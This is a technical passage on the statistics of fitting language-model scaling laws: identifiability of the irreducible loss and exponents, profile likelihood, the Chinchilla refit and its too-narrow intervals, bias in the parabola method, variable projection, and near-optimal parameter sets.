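Data from the line determine only E, the shared exponent and the sum in brackets. Any split of the sum between A and B fits equally well, so there are infinitely many solutions instead of two. In practice, A and B are nearly as hard to separate when the exponents are close but not equal. For example, two terms with coefficients of 0.5 and exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 have a total that stays within 0.0023 of a single term with coefficient 1 and exponent 0.31 over a hundredfold range of N. In principle, one run well off the line is enough to distinguish the exchanged laws and separate A from B. With noisy losses it takes more than one, and choosing those runs is a problem of experimental design.

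### Trading irreducible loss against the exponent

The parameters of a structurally identifiable law can still be very hard to estimate precisely. One example is a law in compute alone, L = E + A x^(−α), where x is compute in multiples of the smallest run. The table compares the parameter values (E, A, α) = (2.0, 1.0, 0.300) with (1.9, 1.1, 0.248).

| Compute | Loss with E = 2.0 | Loss with E = 1.9 |
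|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 10× | 2.501 | 2.521 |
| 100× | 2.251 | 2.251 |
| 10,000× | 2.063 | 2.012 |
| 1,000,000× | 2.016 | 1.936 |

The second curve has further to fall but falls more slowly, and over the first two orders of magnitude these differences almost cancel. The curves agree at both ends of that range and differ by 0.02 in the middle. At a million times the compute they differ by 0.08, in the opposite direction. The second curve reaches a loss of 1.95 at about 260,000 times the smallest run's compute, while the first never reaches it.

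With runs at 1×, 10× and 100×, only the run at 10× distinguishes these two curves. If the random error in a single run has a standard deviation of 0.02, one run at 10× provides little evidence either way.

### Fisher information and the condition number

The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the parameters, relative to the noise. If each observation has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, its entry for parameters j and k is

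I_jk = (1/σ²) Σᵢ (∂f(xᵢ)/∂θ_j)(∂f(xᵢ)/∂θ_k)

The inverse of this matrix gives approximate variances for the estimates. The matrix has no inverse when some small change in the parameters leaves every prediction unchanged to first order. Rothenberg (1971) proved in *Identification in Parametric Models* that, under weak regularity conditions, invertibility is equivalent to local identifiability, meaning that no other nearby parameter value gives the same distribution of data.

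One of those conditions, given in the study notes *Rothenberg (1971)*, is that the matrix has constant rank near the point in question. This is needed because in a model with mean θ³, for example, the information is zero at θ = 0, yet θ is still identifiable there since no other value gives a mean of zero. Even when the conditions hold, an invertible matrix establishes only local identifiability. With enough runs on the line D = kN and α different from β, the matrix for the loss law is invertible even though the exchanged parameters give the same losses. Those parameters lie some distance away, so checking the matrix alone would not reveal them.

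For the law in compute, take one run each at 1×, 10× and 100×, with the first set of parameters as the truth. The standard error of the irreducible loss is then

SE(E) = σ √(1 + 4q² + q⁴)/(1 − q)²

where q is the share of the reducible loss, L − E, that remains after each tenfold increase in compute. Here q is about 0.5 and the standard error is 5.8σ, nearly six times the noise in a single run. As q approaches 1, the curve flattens less and less over the measured range, and the error grows without limit. Runs a hundredfold apart would have a q of 0.25 and a standard error of 2.0σ.

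A has a standard error of 5.7σ, almost as large as E's. Their sum has a standard error of only 1.0σ, because E + A is the predicted loss of the smallest run, which the researchers measured directly. The errors in E and A have a correlation of about −0.98, so when one estimate is too high, the other is nearly always too low. Published tables that give a separate error bar for each parameter don't show this correlation.

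The condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix, measures the imbalance and is about 450 in this example. Parameter values that fit about equally well form an ellipsoid whose longest axis is the square root of 450, or about 21, times as long as its shortest. The data constrain the parameters least along the longest axis, where each 0.1 increase in E comes with a decrease of 0.098 in A and an increase of 0.055 in α. Going from the second curve in the table to the first changes the parameters in almost the same proportions, raising E by 0.1, lowering A by 0.1 and raising α by 0.052.

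A condition number has no absolute meaning because it depends on the units of the parameters. If the parameters are on a logarithmic scale, so that the matrix describes relative changes, the same three runs have a condition number of about 2,050. The standard error of E is the same in either case and is usually more useful to report.

Most of the uncertainty in forecasts at distant scales comes from not knowing the floor, E. At a million times the smallest run's compute, the forecast in this example has a standard error of 5.0σ when E is estimated, about 35 times the 0.14σ it would have if E were known to be 2.0. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) states that its illustrative uncertainty band for extrapolation holds E fixed, and that estimating E adds uncertainty coupled to the other two parameters. It is therefore worth checking whether a published band treats E as known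 or estimated.

### Profile likelihood

Fisher information describes the fitting loss only near its minimum, where it approximates the surface by a parabola. The profile likelihood follows the actual surface. With χ² as the sum of squared residuals, each divided by its noise standard deviation, the profile for one parameter is

PL(θ_j) = min χ²(θ), minimised over all the other parameters

To compute it for E, the analyst fixes E at a trial value, refits A and α, records χ², and moves on to the next value. All values whose χ² lies within 3.84 of the minimum form the 95% interval. Refitting gives the lowest χ² possible at each value of E, which shows how far changes in the other parameters can compensate for a change in E. Variable projection, described in a note to Transtrum, Machta and Sethna (2010), *The geometry of nonlinear least squares with applications to sloppy models*, makes the refitting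 easier. Once the exponents are fixed, the remaining parameters enter linearly, and ordinary linear regression finds their best values.

Suppose that σ is 0.02 and the three measured losses happen to fall exactly on the first curve. The profile then looks like this:

| E held at | Best exponent | Increase in χ² | Forecast at 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.173 | 4.3 | 1.73 |
| 1.8 | 0.219 | 1.7 | 1.86 |
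| 1.9 | 0.253 | 0.6 | 1.93 |
| 2.0 | 0.300 | 0 | 2.02 |
| 2.1 | 0.367 | 1.1 | 2.11 |
| 2.2 | 0.472 | 6.4 | 2.20 |

The 95% interval for E runs from 1.64 to 2.17. Fisher information gives a symmetric interval, 1.77 to 2.23, which is shifted too high. It includes values above 2.17 that the data rule out and excludes values between 1.64 and 1.77 that fit acceptably. Wieland and colleagues show examples from biology in which the Fisher interval is too wide and others in which it is too narrow. They add that profile intervals, unlike Fisher intervals, don't depend on whether the analyst works with a parameter or its logarithm.

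With enough noise, only one of the two methods gives a finite interval for E. As E falls without limit and the other parameters adjust, the best-fitting curve approaches a straight line in the logarithm of compute. That line misses the three points by only a limited amount, so χ² levels off. Once σ exceeds about 0.052, χ² levels off below the 95% threshold, and the interval for E has no lower end. This is practical non-identifiability in the strict sense of Raue and colleagues. Because a loss cannot be negative, the interval in practice extends down to zero, so the data are compatible with no irreducible loss. At σ = 0.06, Fisher information still gives a finite interval, from 1.32 to 2.68. Raue and colleagues explain that it always does for a structurally identifiable parameter, because it approximates the χ² surface with a parabola, which keeps rising where the real surface flattens out.

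Profiles describe only one parameter at a time. They also rely on refitting to find the true minimum at each step, which is not guaranteed for the full loss law. Mlodozeniec and Frei address both limitations by mapping the whole set of near-optimal fits, with guaranteed bounds.

### Tight combinations, loose parameters

The pattern of one well-determined sum and two poorly determined parts appears in many fields, often in a much more extreme form. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) describes an earlier model of how cells respond to growth factors, with 48 parameters fitted to 68 data points from 14 experiments. After fitting, the 95% interval of every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. The model still made usefully tight predictions about the effects of interventions in the cell, and experiments confirmed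 some of them.

Physicists call such models sloppy. Their predictions respond strongly to a few "stiff" combinations of parameters and hardly at all to many "sloppy" ones, with no clear cut-off between the two. Gutenkunst and colleagues found this pattern in all 17 models they examined from the literature. In all but one, the eigenvalues spanned a factor of more than a million, so the longest axis of the ellipsoid was over a thousand times the length of the shortest. Collecting large amounts of data of the same kind would not solve this problem. They calculated that with a hundred data points per parameter, 10% noise and a model known to be correct, many parameters in most of the models would still be uncertain by more than 100%.

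They list sums of exponentials among the other sloppy problems. Since N^(−α) equals e^(−α log N), the loss law on the line D = kN is a constant plus two decaying exponentials in the logarithm of network size, N. The two terms are so hard to separate because they decay at similar rates. The review *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) connects the geometry of sloppy models to optimisation, machine learning and model simplification.

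Gutenkunst and colleagues conclude from their results that modellers should focus more on predictions and less on parameters. That is good advice if the predictions of interest depend on the stiff parameter combinations, as interpolation along a scaling curve does. Distant extrapolation depends mostly on E, which the data determine poorly, so a scaling law can predict very well within the measured range and still be of little use for the question that motivated the study.

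Wieland and colleagues recommend checking whether a particular prediction is safe by computing a prediction profile. This method fixes the prediction at a trial value, refits everything under that constraint, and records χ². In the three-run example with σ = 0.02, the 95% interval for the loss is 2.46 to 2.54 at 10× and 1.75 to 2.17 at 1,000,000×, which is more than five times as wide. Both intervals assume that the formula is correct at every scale.

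If the interval is too wide, Wieland and colleagues see two options, which are to measure something new or to simplify the model. For runs on the line, one could merge the two shrinking terms into one. The simpler law would predict losses on the line about as well as before, but it could no longer be used to decide how to divide compute between network and text. Fixing a parameter at an assumed value also narrows the intervals, but the result is then only as reliable as the assumption.

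### Small language models with an uncertain floor

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in real training runs. They asked whether experiments on very small language models could replace ones that need more compute. At each of four sizes, from 4 to 34 million parameters, they trained over 800 networks with randomly chosen hyperparameters, which are settings, such as learning rate, that researchers pick before training. They then fitted the loss law to the best loss found for each combination of size and token count.

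Extrapolation worked well over moderate distances. For networks of 268 million parameters, eight times the largest size in the fit, the mean squared error of the predictions was 0.00002, which corresponds to a typical error in loss of about 0.004 bits per character.

To see how much a fit depends on luck, Lourie and colleagues compared independent estimates, each based on 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data but separated further out, and they report that the irreducible loss "varies wildly across estimates". Because the seeds were the same throughout, the differences came mainly from how close each random search happened to get to the best hyperparameters. They conclude that estimates of the irreducible loss are unreliable until the curve begins to level off. This agrees with the formula for SE(E), in which the error grows very large when the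 measured range shows little flattening.

The narrow range of token counts probably contributed. The researchers evaluated every network at eight points during training but discarded the two earliest because short runs fitted the law poorly. This improved predictions on held-out sizes but reduced the range of token counts at each size from a factor of 8 to a factor of 2.7, which leaves less information about the data term. They also tried setting the two exponents equal, which removes one parameter. That slightly improved predictions at the largest size but worsened them at intermediate sizes.

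In an appendix, Lourie and colleagues analyse which measurements affect a forecast most. For simplicity, they treat the law as a straight line in logarithms, which amounts to assuming that the irreducible loss E is known. Errors at the ends of the range then change the forecast most, and an error in the middle is not amplified. That conclusion fails when E has to be estimated. In the three-run example, an error of +0.01 in the smallest, middle or largest run shifts the forecast at 1,000,000× by +0.008, −0.034 or +0.036 respectively. The estimate of E depends on how sharply the curve bends, which the middle run strongly affects.

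Uncertainty about the irreducible loss affected a design choice in Lourie and colleagues' case study. Transformers, the standard type of language model, contain normalisation layers that keep their internal signals at a stable scale. These layers can go before each main block (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). When Lourie and colleagues gave each design its own irreducible loss, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at sizes larger than any they had tested. When they assumed a shared irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead. Both fits predicted the loss at a held-out size about equally well, so validation gave no basis for choosing between them.

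The held-out test was weaker than it looks because the fit used networks of only two sizes, 4 and 34 million parameters, which cannot determine E, A and α together. The slight differences in size among the sampled networks add almost no information. The final comparison included a third size, 134 million parameters, and three sizes are the minimum needed to determine all three values. Lourie and colleagues prefer pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better over the range of sizes they measured, not because of the distant forecast.

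## Errors made by the fitting procedure: the Chinchilla law refitted

An estimate can be wrong even when the data are good enough to determine the parameter. The optimiser may stop before it reaches the best-fitting values, or the method may replace the true curve with an approximation whose minimum is in a slightly different place. Both have happened with the Chinchilla law. The early stop was discovered because Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the same exponent in three ways and one estimate differed from the other two.

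### Three estimates of one exponent

The exponent a is defined by N* ∝ C^a, where C is the compute budget and N* is the network size that gives the lowest loss for that budget. If a is 0.5, network size and training text should grow equally fast.

For the envelope method, Hoffmann and colleagues trained each network size four times, with training lengths that spanned a factor of 16. They smoothed and interpolated the loss curve of every run, which gave them a loss for any amount of compute along the way. At 1,500 values of compute they picked the run with the lowest loss and noted its network size. A power law through these sizes had an exponent of 0.50. (The 1,500 sizes come from far fewer runs, so they are nowhere near 1,500 independent measurements.)

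The parabola method uses only final losses. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs and trained networks of many sizes at each, setting the number of tokens so that every run used the whole budget. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to the losses as a function of the logarithm of network size and took its lowest point as the best size. They then fitted a power law to the nine best sizes as a function of compute and got an exponent of 0.49.

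The direct fit estimates all five parameters of the loss law at once and calculates a as β/(α + β). For each run, let r be the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the observed loss. The fitting loss is the Huber loss:

Huber(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) if |r| > δ

The Huber loss penalizes small residuals by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size, which limits the influence of outlying runs. Hoffmann and colleagues set δ, the threshold between small and large, to 0.001, a difference of about 0.1% between predicted and observed loss. With larger values of δ, the fitted curve followed the low-compute runs too closely and predicted larger held-out runs poorly.

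They minimised this fitting loss with L-BFGS, an algorithm that steps downhill using the slope and an estimate of the curvature. Because it can stop at a local minimum, a low point that is not the lowest, they ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points (five values each for α, β and log E, and six each for log A and log B) and kept the best result. The resulting exponent was 0.46.

The exponents 0.46 and 0.50 are close, but at Gopher's compute budget the direct fit gave a best size of 40 billion parameters and the envelope method gave 67 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap to the Huber loss, which put less weight on the low-compute runs, combined with a slight curvature in the relation between budget and best size. Their explanation was reasonable, but a replication found a simpler cause.

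### The optimiser that stopped early

Hoffmann and colleagues did not publish their losses as a table, so the team behind *Chinchilla Scaling* read them off a figure. The position of each point gave the network size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. This yielded 245 runs. The team set aside five with unusually high losses, all trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and fitted the law to the other 240 with the same Huber loss and the same grid of starting points. The original law, with the unrounded values that the team found in the paper's source files, is

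L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

and the refitted law is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table compares them with the rounded version printed in the original paper. The last three columns are calculated from the equations, using Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs.

| Version of the law | Loss at 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | Best network at Gopher's budget | Tokens per parameter |
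|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 2.580 | 32 billion | 93 |
| Original, unrounded | 2.531 | 40 billion | 59 |
| Refitted | 2.530 | 72 billion | 18 |

Most of the visible misfit came from rounding. The printed value of β is 0.28 instead of 0.2849. Because β is the exponent on D, this difference makes the data term 13% too large at 10^11 tokens. Using the unrounded values closed about 87% of the gap in log-likelihood between the printed law and the best fit.

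The remaining 13% affects the advice far more. Near the measured runs, the unrounded original and the refit can predict almost the same loss, as the table's first column of numbers shows, yet the network recommended under the refit is 1.8 times as large. This is again the trade-off between irreducible loss and exponent. E and β are both too low in the original, and the two errors nearly cancel, but only within the measured range. At the 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens estimated for Llama 3, the original law predicts a loss of 1.811 and the refit 1.892.

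One of the lead researchers on the original paper explained that the optimiser had stopped too soon because the code averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. Averaging doesn't move the minimum, but it makes the fitting loss and its slope several hundred times smaller, and an optimiser of this kind stops when its progress or the slope falls below a preset tolerance. The small δ probably made this worse, because a run that the curve misses by 1% adds only about 0.00001 to the sum. Where the surface is nearly flat, as it is when E and β change together, the optimiser can stop even at a poor estimate.

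According to *Chinchilla Scaling*, the original estimates imply about 70 tokens per parameter and the refit about 20, though the exact ratios depend on the compute budget. The Chinchilla model was trained on 20, in line with the envelope and parabola methods, so the bad fit did little practical damage. If Hoffmann and colleagues had built the 40-billion-parameter network instead, its loss would have been about 0.003 higher under the refitted law, equivalent to wasting 11% of the compute.

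Including the five excluded runs doesn't change this conclusion. β rises from 0.37 to 0.45 and B from about 2,100 to 12,500, with a standard error for B of almost 62,000, but a stays at 0.51. The data determine the ratio of exponents far better than B.

### An interval fifty times too narrow

The early stop also made the error bars too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an 80% interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455 from the direct fit, compared with 0.462 to 0.534 from the parabola method. *Chinchilla Scaling* found a standard error of 0.018, which gives an interval about 0.05 wide, roughly fifty times the reported width. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the original would take 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

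The Chinchilla interval was computed by refitting the law to 100 random samples, each containing 80% of the runs. If these samples were drawn without replacement, the spread would be about half that of a standard bootstrap, a reduction far too small to explain a factor of fifty. The better explanation is that the optimiser hardly moved from its starting values in each refit, so the estimates barely varied, regardless of how much the samples differed.

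Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, checked the correction with more precise data. They decoded 115 runs from the drawing instructions in the original paper's file, using a plot that shows the loss on an axis instead of a colour scale. They estimated a at 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide. This largely rules out the objection that the wide interval came from misreading colours, but it is not new experimental evidence because the losses come from the same set of training runs.

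Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap refit from the solution for the full dataset instead of fitting each resample independently. Many analysts take this shortcut to save time. It should do little harm if the optimiser then runs to convergence, and *Chinchilla Scaling* also skipped the grid of starting points in its bootstrap without getting a narrow interval. The problem arises when the refits share a starting point and the optimiser stops after a step or two. Repeating a few refits with a much stricter tolerance would reveal it.

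### Why parabolas miss the minimum

The parabola method gave a sensible answer for Chinchilla and doesn't need a delicate optimiser, which helps explain why Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and others have used it. But Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that it can give the wrong network size even when the losses contain no noise and the loss law is exactly right.

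Let w be the natural logarithm of N/N*, so that w = 0 at the best size. Along a fixed budget, a larger network leaves less compute for text, and the law becomes

L(w) = E + P e^(−αw) + Q e^(βw)

P and Q are the network and data terms at the best size. Because the slope is zero there, αP must equal βQ. A parabola can reproduce the height, slope and curvature of this valley at its lowest point. The next term in the expansion, which a parabola leaves out, is

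αP(β² − α²)w³/6

This term is zero only if the two exponents are equal. If α is larger than β, the valley is steeper on the side of the small networks, and the fitted parabola compensates by shifting its minimum towards larger ones. With 15 evenly spaced sizes centred on the true optimum, least squares puts the minimum at about

w ≈ 0.114(α − β)h²

where h is half the width of the grid in natural logarithms. For α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and a grid from one-sixteenth to sixteen times the best size, w is 0.052, so the estimated network is about 5% too large and the token count about 5% too small. Czech and colleagues' noise-free simulation gives the same error, 5.1%. It falls to 0.3% when the grid extends only a factor of two in each direction. With exponents of 0.465 and 0.155, which are at the unequal end of what researchers have reported, the token count is 23% too small on the wide grid and 1.7%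 too small on the narrow one.

The shift is the same at every budget, so the exponent a is exactly right, but every recommended size is wrong by the same factor. Checking only the exponent would not reveal the error.

So far the grids have been centred on the true optimum, which researchers don't know in advance. Suppose every grid is centred on three times the best token count. The estimates are then too high even if α and β are equal. With exponents of 0.31 and a very narrow grid, the error is about 4%. A wider grid reduces this error because it covers more of the valley. Narrowing the grid to reduce the error from unequal exponents therefore makes the method more sensitive to a badly placed centre.

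If the grid is further off-centre at larger budgets, the exponent is wrong as well, and the error in the recommended size grows the further the law is extrapolated. Czech and colleagues simulated a grid that was perfectly centred at the lowest budget and drifted until, at the highest, it was centred on three times the best token count. When they extrapolated to a thousand times the largest budget, the token count was off by up to 35% if the exponents were very unequal. They see signs of off-centre and drifting grids in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

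To estimate the effect this might have in practice, they read the individual runs off Llama 3's published figure. Their parabola fit reproduced Meta's reported exponent, which suggests they recovered the data well. The parabola fit, extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit to the same runs. If the direct fit is right, Meta should have planned for roughly 10 trillion tokens instead of 16.55 trillion, and for a network about 1.6 times larger.

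Czech and colleagues put the resulting waste at 6.5% of the training compute, or $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million. They define waste as the compute that Meta could have saved by reaching the same loss with the best split. A 60% error costs so little because the valley is flat near its lowest point. For moderate errors, the wasted share is approximately

(α + β)w²/2

With w = log 1.6 = 0.47 and exponents that add up to 0.6, this comes to 6.6%. The flatness that makes the best size hard to locate also means that getting it wrong has a fairly small effect.

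The 6.5% is a disagreement between two fits, since nobody knows the true optimum at that scale. Unequal exponents explain little of it. When Czech and colleagues simulated Llama 3's nearly equal exponents on a narrow, drifting grid, the waste was only 0.2%. In the real data, removing the off-centre points and the budgets whose valleys had no clear curvature made the two methods nearly agree. The disagreement here seems to come mostly from where Meta's runs happened to lie, which a direct fit handles better than a set of parabolas does.

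### Solving for three parameters exactly

Researchers often avoid the direct fit because five-parameter optimisation has a reputation for instability. Czech and colleagues trace much of that instability to differences in scale. In one noise-free example, with exponents of 0.465 and 0.155, the condition number of the fitting loss was 3.5 × 10^11. The loss changed sharply with the exponents but almost not at all with A and B, so an optimiser could improve the exponents and meet its stopping rule while A and B were still wrong.

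Variable projection, the shortcut that helped with profile likelihoods, removes A, B and E from the search. The procedure has four steps:

1. Lay a grid over plausible values of α and β.
2. At each grid point, regress the losses on N^(−α) and D^(−β), which gives E (the intercept), A and B exactly, and record the sum of squared residuals.
3. Start an optimiser from the best grid point and let it adjust only α and β, solving again for the other three at every step.
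4. Report the final exponents together with their E, A and B.

A grid of 1,024 points provides 32 values for each of two exponents, but only four for each of five parameters. In the example above, the condition number fell from 3.5 × 10^11 to about 11. Czech and colleagues use a version of the regression that doesn't allow E, A or B to be negative, because negative values would make no physical sense.

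They compared the methods on 9,216 simulated datasets with unequal exponents, drifting grids and random noise. The table shows each method's largest error in the exponent a.

| Method | Largest error in a |
|---|---|
| Parabolas | 716% |
| Direct fit from one random starting point | 296% |
| Direct fit with a grid of starting points, on log loss | 44% |
| Variable projection | 34% |

These conditions were chosen to be difficult for parabolas, and some of the datasets had only eight runs. However, parabolas also did worse in a test designed to suit them, with equal exponents and perfectly centred grids. The variance of their exponent estimates was about eight times that of the other methods. One likely reason is that nine budgets require 27 coefficients for the parabolas and two for the power law, whereas the loss law has only five parameters. The gap between variable projection and a careful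 direct fit is much smaller, and part of it may exist because the simulated noise matched the assumptions of variable projection.

The main restriction is that the exact solution works only for squared error in the loss itself. Hoffmann and colleagues instead applied a Huber loss to errors in the logarithm of the loss. A single linear regression can't minimise that objective, because the logarithm of E + A/N^α + B/D^β is not linear in E, A and B, and the Huber loss is not a sum of squares. Squared error is the maximum-likelihood choice when the noise is normal and equally large for every run, but a few bad runs can badly distort the fit. Czech and colleagues usually remove outliers first, which requires deciding which runs count as outliers.

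The choice between squared error and Huber loss can affect the answer as much as sampling error does. On 217 of the Chinchilla runs below 10^21 FLOPs, a squared-error fit gave an irreducible loss of 1.905 and a β of 0.459, while a Huber fit gave 1.827 and 0.408. The difference of 0.08 in the irreducible loss is more than twice the standard error that *Chinchilla Scaling* reported. The exponent a hardly changed, from 0.567 to 0.557.

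Readers of other scaling studies often can't check for such effects. According to Czech and colleagues, *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 scaling-law papers, found that more than half did not fully specify the optimiser, the fitting loss or the starting points.

### Errors that enter before the fit

Even a perfect fitting procedure would not have resolved the best-known disagreement about scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) estimated a at 0.73, which implies that most additional compute should go to larger networks. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to Kaplan's training runs, which all used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the optimiser's steps during training) regardless of their length. The loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point, so training on less text looked worse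 than it was.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) summarises later work that found other causes. Porian and colleagues (2024) explained the discrepancy by the compute used by the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up phase at the start of training, and the need to tune the optimiser differently at different scales. Pearce and Song (2024) attributed much of it to Kaplan's team leaving the embeddings, the table that converts each token into a list of numbers, out of the parameter count.

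This omission matters because embeddings make up a much larger share of the parameters in small networks. The smallest Chinchilla network has a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens and a width of 512, so its embedding table holds 16.5 million of its 42 million parameters, or about 40%. In the largest network the share is about 1%. Leaving out the embeddings therefore greatly reduces the parameter counts of small networks but hardly changes those of large ones. The loss then seems to fall more slowly with size, which makes the fitted α too low and β/(α + β) too high.

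Pearce and Song found an α of 0.366 with embeddings and 0.135 without. Combining 0.135 with the refitted Chinchilla β of 0.366 gives an a of 0.73, which matches Kaplan's value exactly. The exact match is partly luck, because the numbers come from different experiments, but the error clearly has the right direction and size.

### Does the Chinchilla advice survive?

Schaeffer and colleagues asked whether practitioners can still rely on the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. They found that Chinchilla's parameter counts were ambiguous. When they recalculated the sizes of the 50 networks from the published architectures with a standard formula, none matched the reported size, and the differences averaged 7.4% and reached 15.2%. Counting five attention matrices per layer instead of four reproduced 44 of the 50 reported sizes. They refitted the law with each of the three sets of counts, and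 the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

Algebra explains much of this stability. If every count is wrong by the same factor c, then

A/N^α = (A c^α)/(cN)^α

and the fit absorbs the whole error into A. The exponents stay the same, and the ratio of tokens to parameters changes only by a constant factor. The real discrepancies ranged from 3.6% to 15.2%, so they were not perfectly proportional, but they were close enough to have little effect.

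Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. The results were most sensitive to systematic distortions that change small and large networks by different proportions. Stretching the range of sizes, by raising each count's ratio to the geometric mean to a power s, divided α by s. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters also changed α, for the same reason that omitting the embeddings did. Going from subtracting 40 million parameters to adding 40 million raised α from 0.20 to 0.48 and the irreducible loss from 1.57 to 1.90. With β at 0.366, the lower α would make the best ratio of tokens to parameters halve with each tenfold increase in compute, and the higher α would make it grow by 37%. These are extreme distortions for a dataset whose smallest network has 42 million parameters. Random errors in the counts mainly widened the intervals and lowered α somewhat,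 as noise in an explanatory variable generally does.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the Chinchilla advice is robust. This seems right for the claim that network size and training text should grow at about the same rate, especially since the direct fit agrees with the envelope and parabola methods once the optimiser converges. But they used the same runs, loss law and fitting code as *Chinchilla Scaling*, so their tests could not detect an error in any of these. Their tests also varied the inputs, which does little to show how far the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter holds beyond the data. *Chinchilla Scaling* found that, at budgets of 10^26 FLOPs or more, its refitted law was compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

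## Fits that match the data equally well but forecast differently

Even an optimiser that reaches the minimum returns only one curve. Other curves may fit the same runs almost as well but disagree about larger scales, and the usual output does not show them. Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a search that finds the full range of forecasts from such curves, with a proof that it leaves none out.

### The near-optimal set

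Write F(θ) for the fitting loss and F_min for its lowest value within a stated search region. The near-optimal set at tolerance ε contains every θ in that region with

F(θ) ≤ F_min + ε

Statisticians also call it the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

The set resembles a confidence region, but ε is a difference in fitting loss and corresponds to a probability only under a model of the noise. Coker, Rudin and King (2018), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, ask how far an honest analyst could move a result, such as a forecast, while keeping the fitting loss below a threshold. This range is meaningful even without random sampling. If the fitting loss is based on a likelihood, the range is also a profile-likelihood interval, and the threshold determines its confidence level. For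 one quantity and normal noise, a 95% interval corresponds to a rise of 3.84 in χ² above its minimum.

The confidence level implied by a tolerance set as a percentage of the minimum depends on the number of runs and parameters. If the noise is normal, the formula is right and the fit uses least squares, the best fit to n runs with p parameters has a χ² of about n − p, so a 1% tolerance allows a rise of about 0.01(n − p). With ten runs and three parameters, the allowed rise is 0.07, which corresponds to a confidence level of about 21%. A 95% interval would need a tolerance of 55%. A 1% tolerance gives a 95% interval only when there are about 390 runs.

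*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) widens the set to limit the chance of wrongly excluding a model whose true average loss is within ε of a reference model's. Keeping that chance below δ adds 2B√(log(1/δ)/(2n)) to the tolerance, where n is the number of observations and B is a bound on the difference in loss for any single observation. With 100 observations and δ = 0.05, the extra tolerance is about 0.24B. This guarantee requires independent random observations, which a planned grid of training runs does not provide. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) instead builds two sets from a fixed list of candidate models. At a stated confidence level, the inner set contains only models that truly belong and the outer set contains all of them, whatever the tolerance.

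### Ruling out a whole box of parameters

The search depends on a change of variables. Take the law L = E + A x^(−α), where x is compute, and let x_min be the smallest run's compute. Define

s = log₁₀(x/x_min), P = A x_min^(−α), q = 10^(−α)

The law becomes

L = E + P q^s

P is the reducible loss of the smallest run, and q, as before, is the share that remains after each tenfold increase in compute. (Mlodozeniec and Frei use natural logarithms, which doesn't change the method.) Since s is never negative for a run in the data, raising E, P or q never lowers the predictions.

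An interval for each of the three parameters defines a box of possible curves. The corner with all three parameters at their lowest gives the lowest prediction for every run, and the opposite corner gives the highest. If a measured loss lies outside that range, every curve in the box misses it by at least the distance to the nearer end. Adding up these unavoidable errors gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box. Using the farther end for each run gives an upper bound.

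We can try this by hand with the three runs from the earlier example, at 1×, 10× and 100× the smallest compute. We start with a box with E from 2.1 to 2.2, P from 0.8 to 0.9 and q from 0.4 to 0.8, and split it at q = 0.6.

| Compute | Measured loss | Whole box | Half with q from 0.4 to 0.6 | Half with q from 0.6 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.000 | 2.900–3.100 | 2.900–3.100 | 2.900–3.100 |
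| 10× | 2.501 | 2.420–2.920 | 2.420–2.740 | 2.580–2.920 |
| 100× | 2.251 | 2.228–2.776 | 2.228–2.524 | 2.388–2.776 |

All three losses fall within the ranges of predictions across the whole box, so the lower bound on its χ² is zero and the search has to keep it. In the half with the larger q, even the lowest predictions are too high by 0.079 at 10× and 0.137 at 100×. With σ = 0.02, every curve in that half has a χ² of at least (0.079/0.02)² + (0.137/0.02)², or about 62. The best fit has a χ² of zero and the tolerance is 3.84, so the search can discard that half.

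The other half still has a lower bound of zero, but its upper bound is about 354, so it may contain bad fits as well as good ones and has to be split again. The bounds are loose at first because the parameters that suit one run best may not suit another, but they tighten as the boxes shrink.

To find a fit within ε of the minimum, the search repeats the same few operations:

1. Start with one box that covers the search region.
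2. Take the box with the smallest lower bound and halve it along its widest side.
3. Test a curve from each half and keep the best fit found so far.
4. Discard any half whose lower bound is no better than that fit.
5. Stop when the best fit is within ε of the smallest lower bound still in play.

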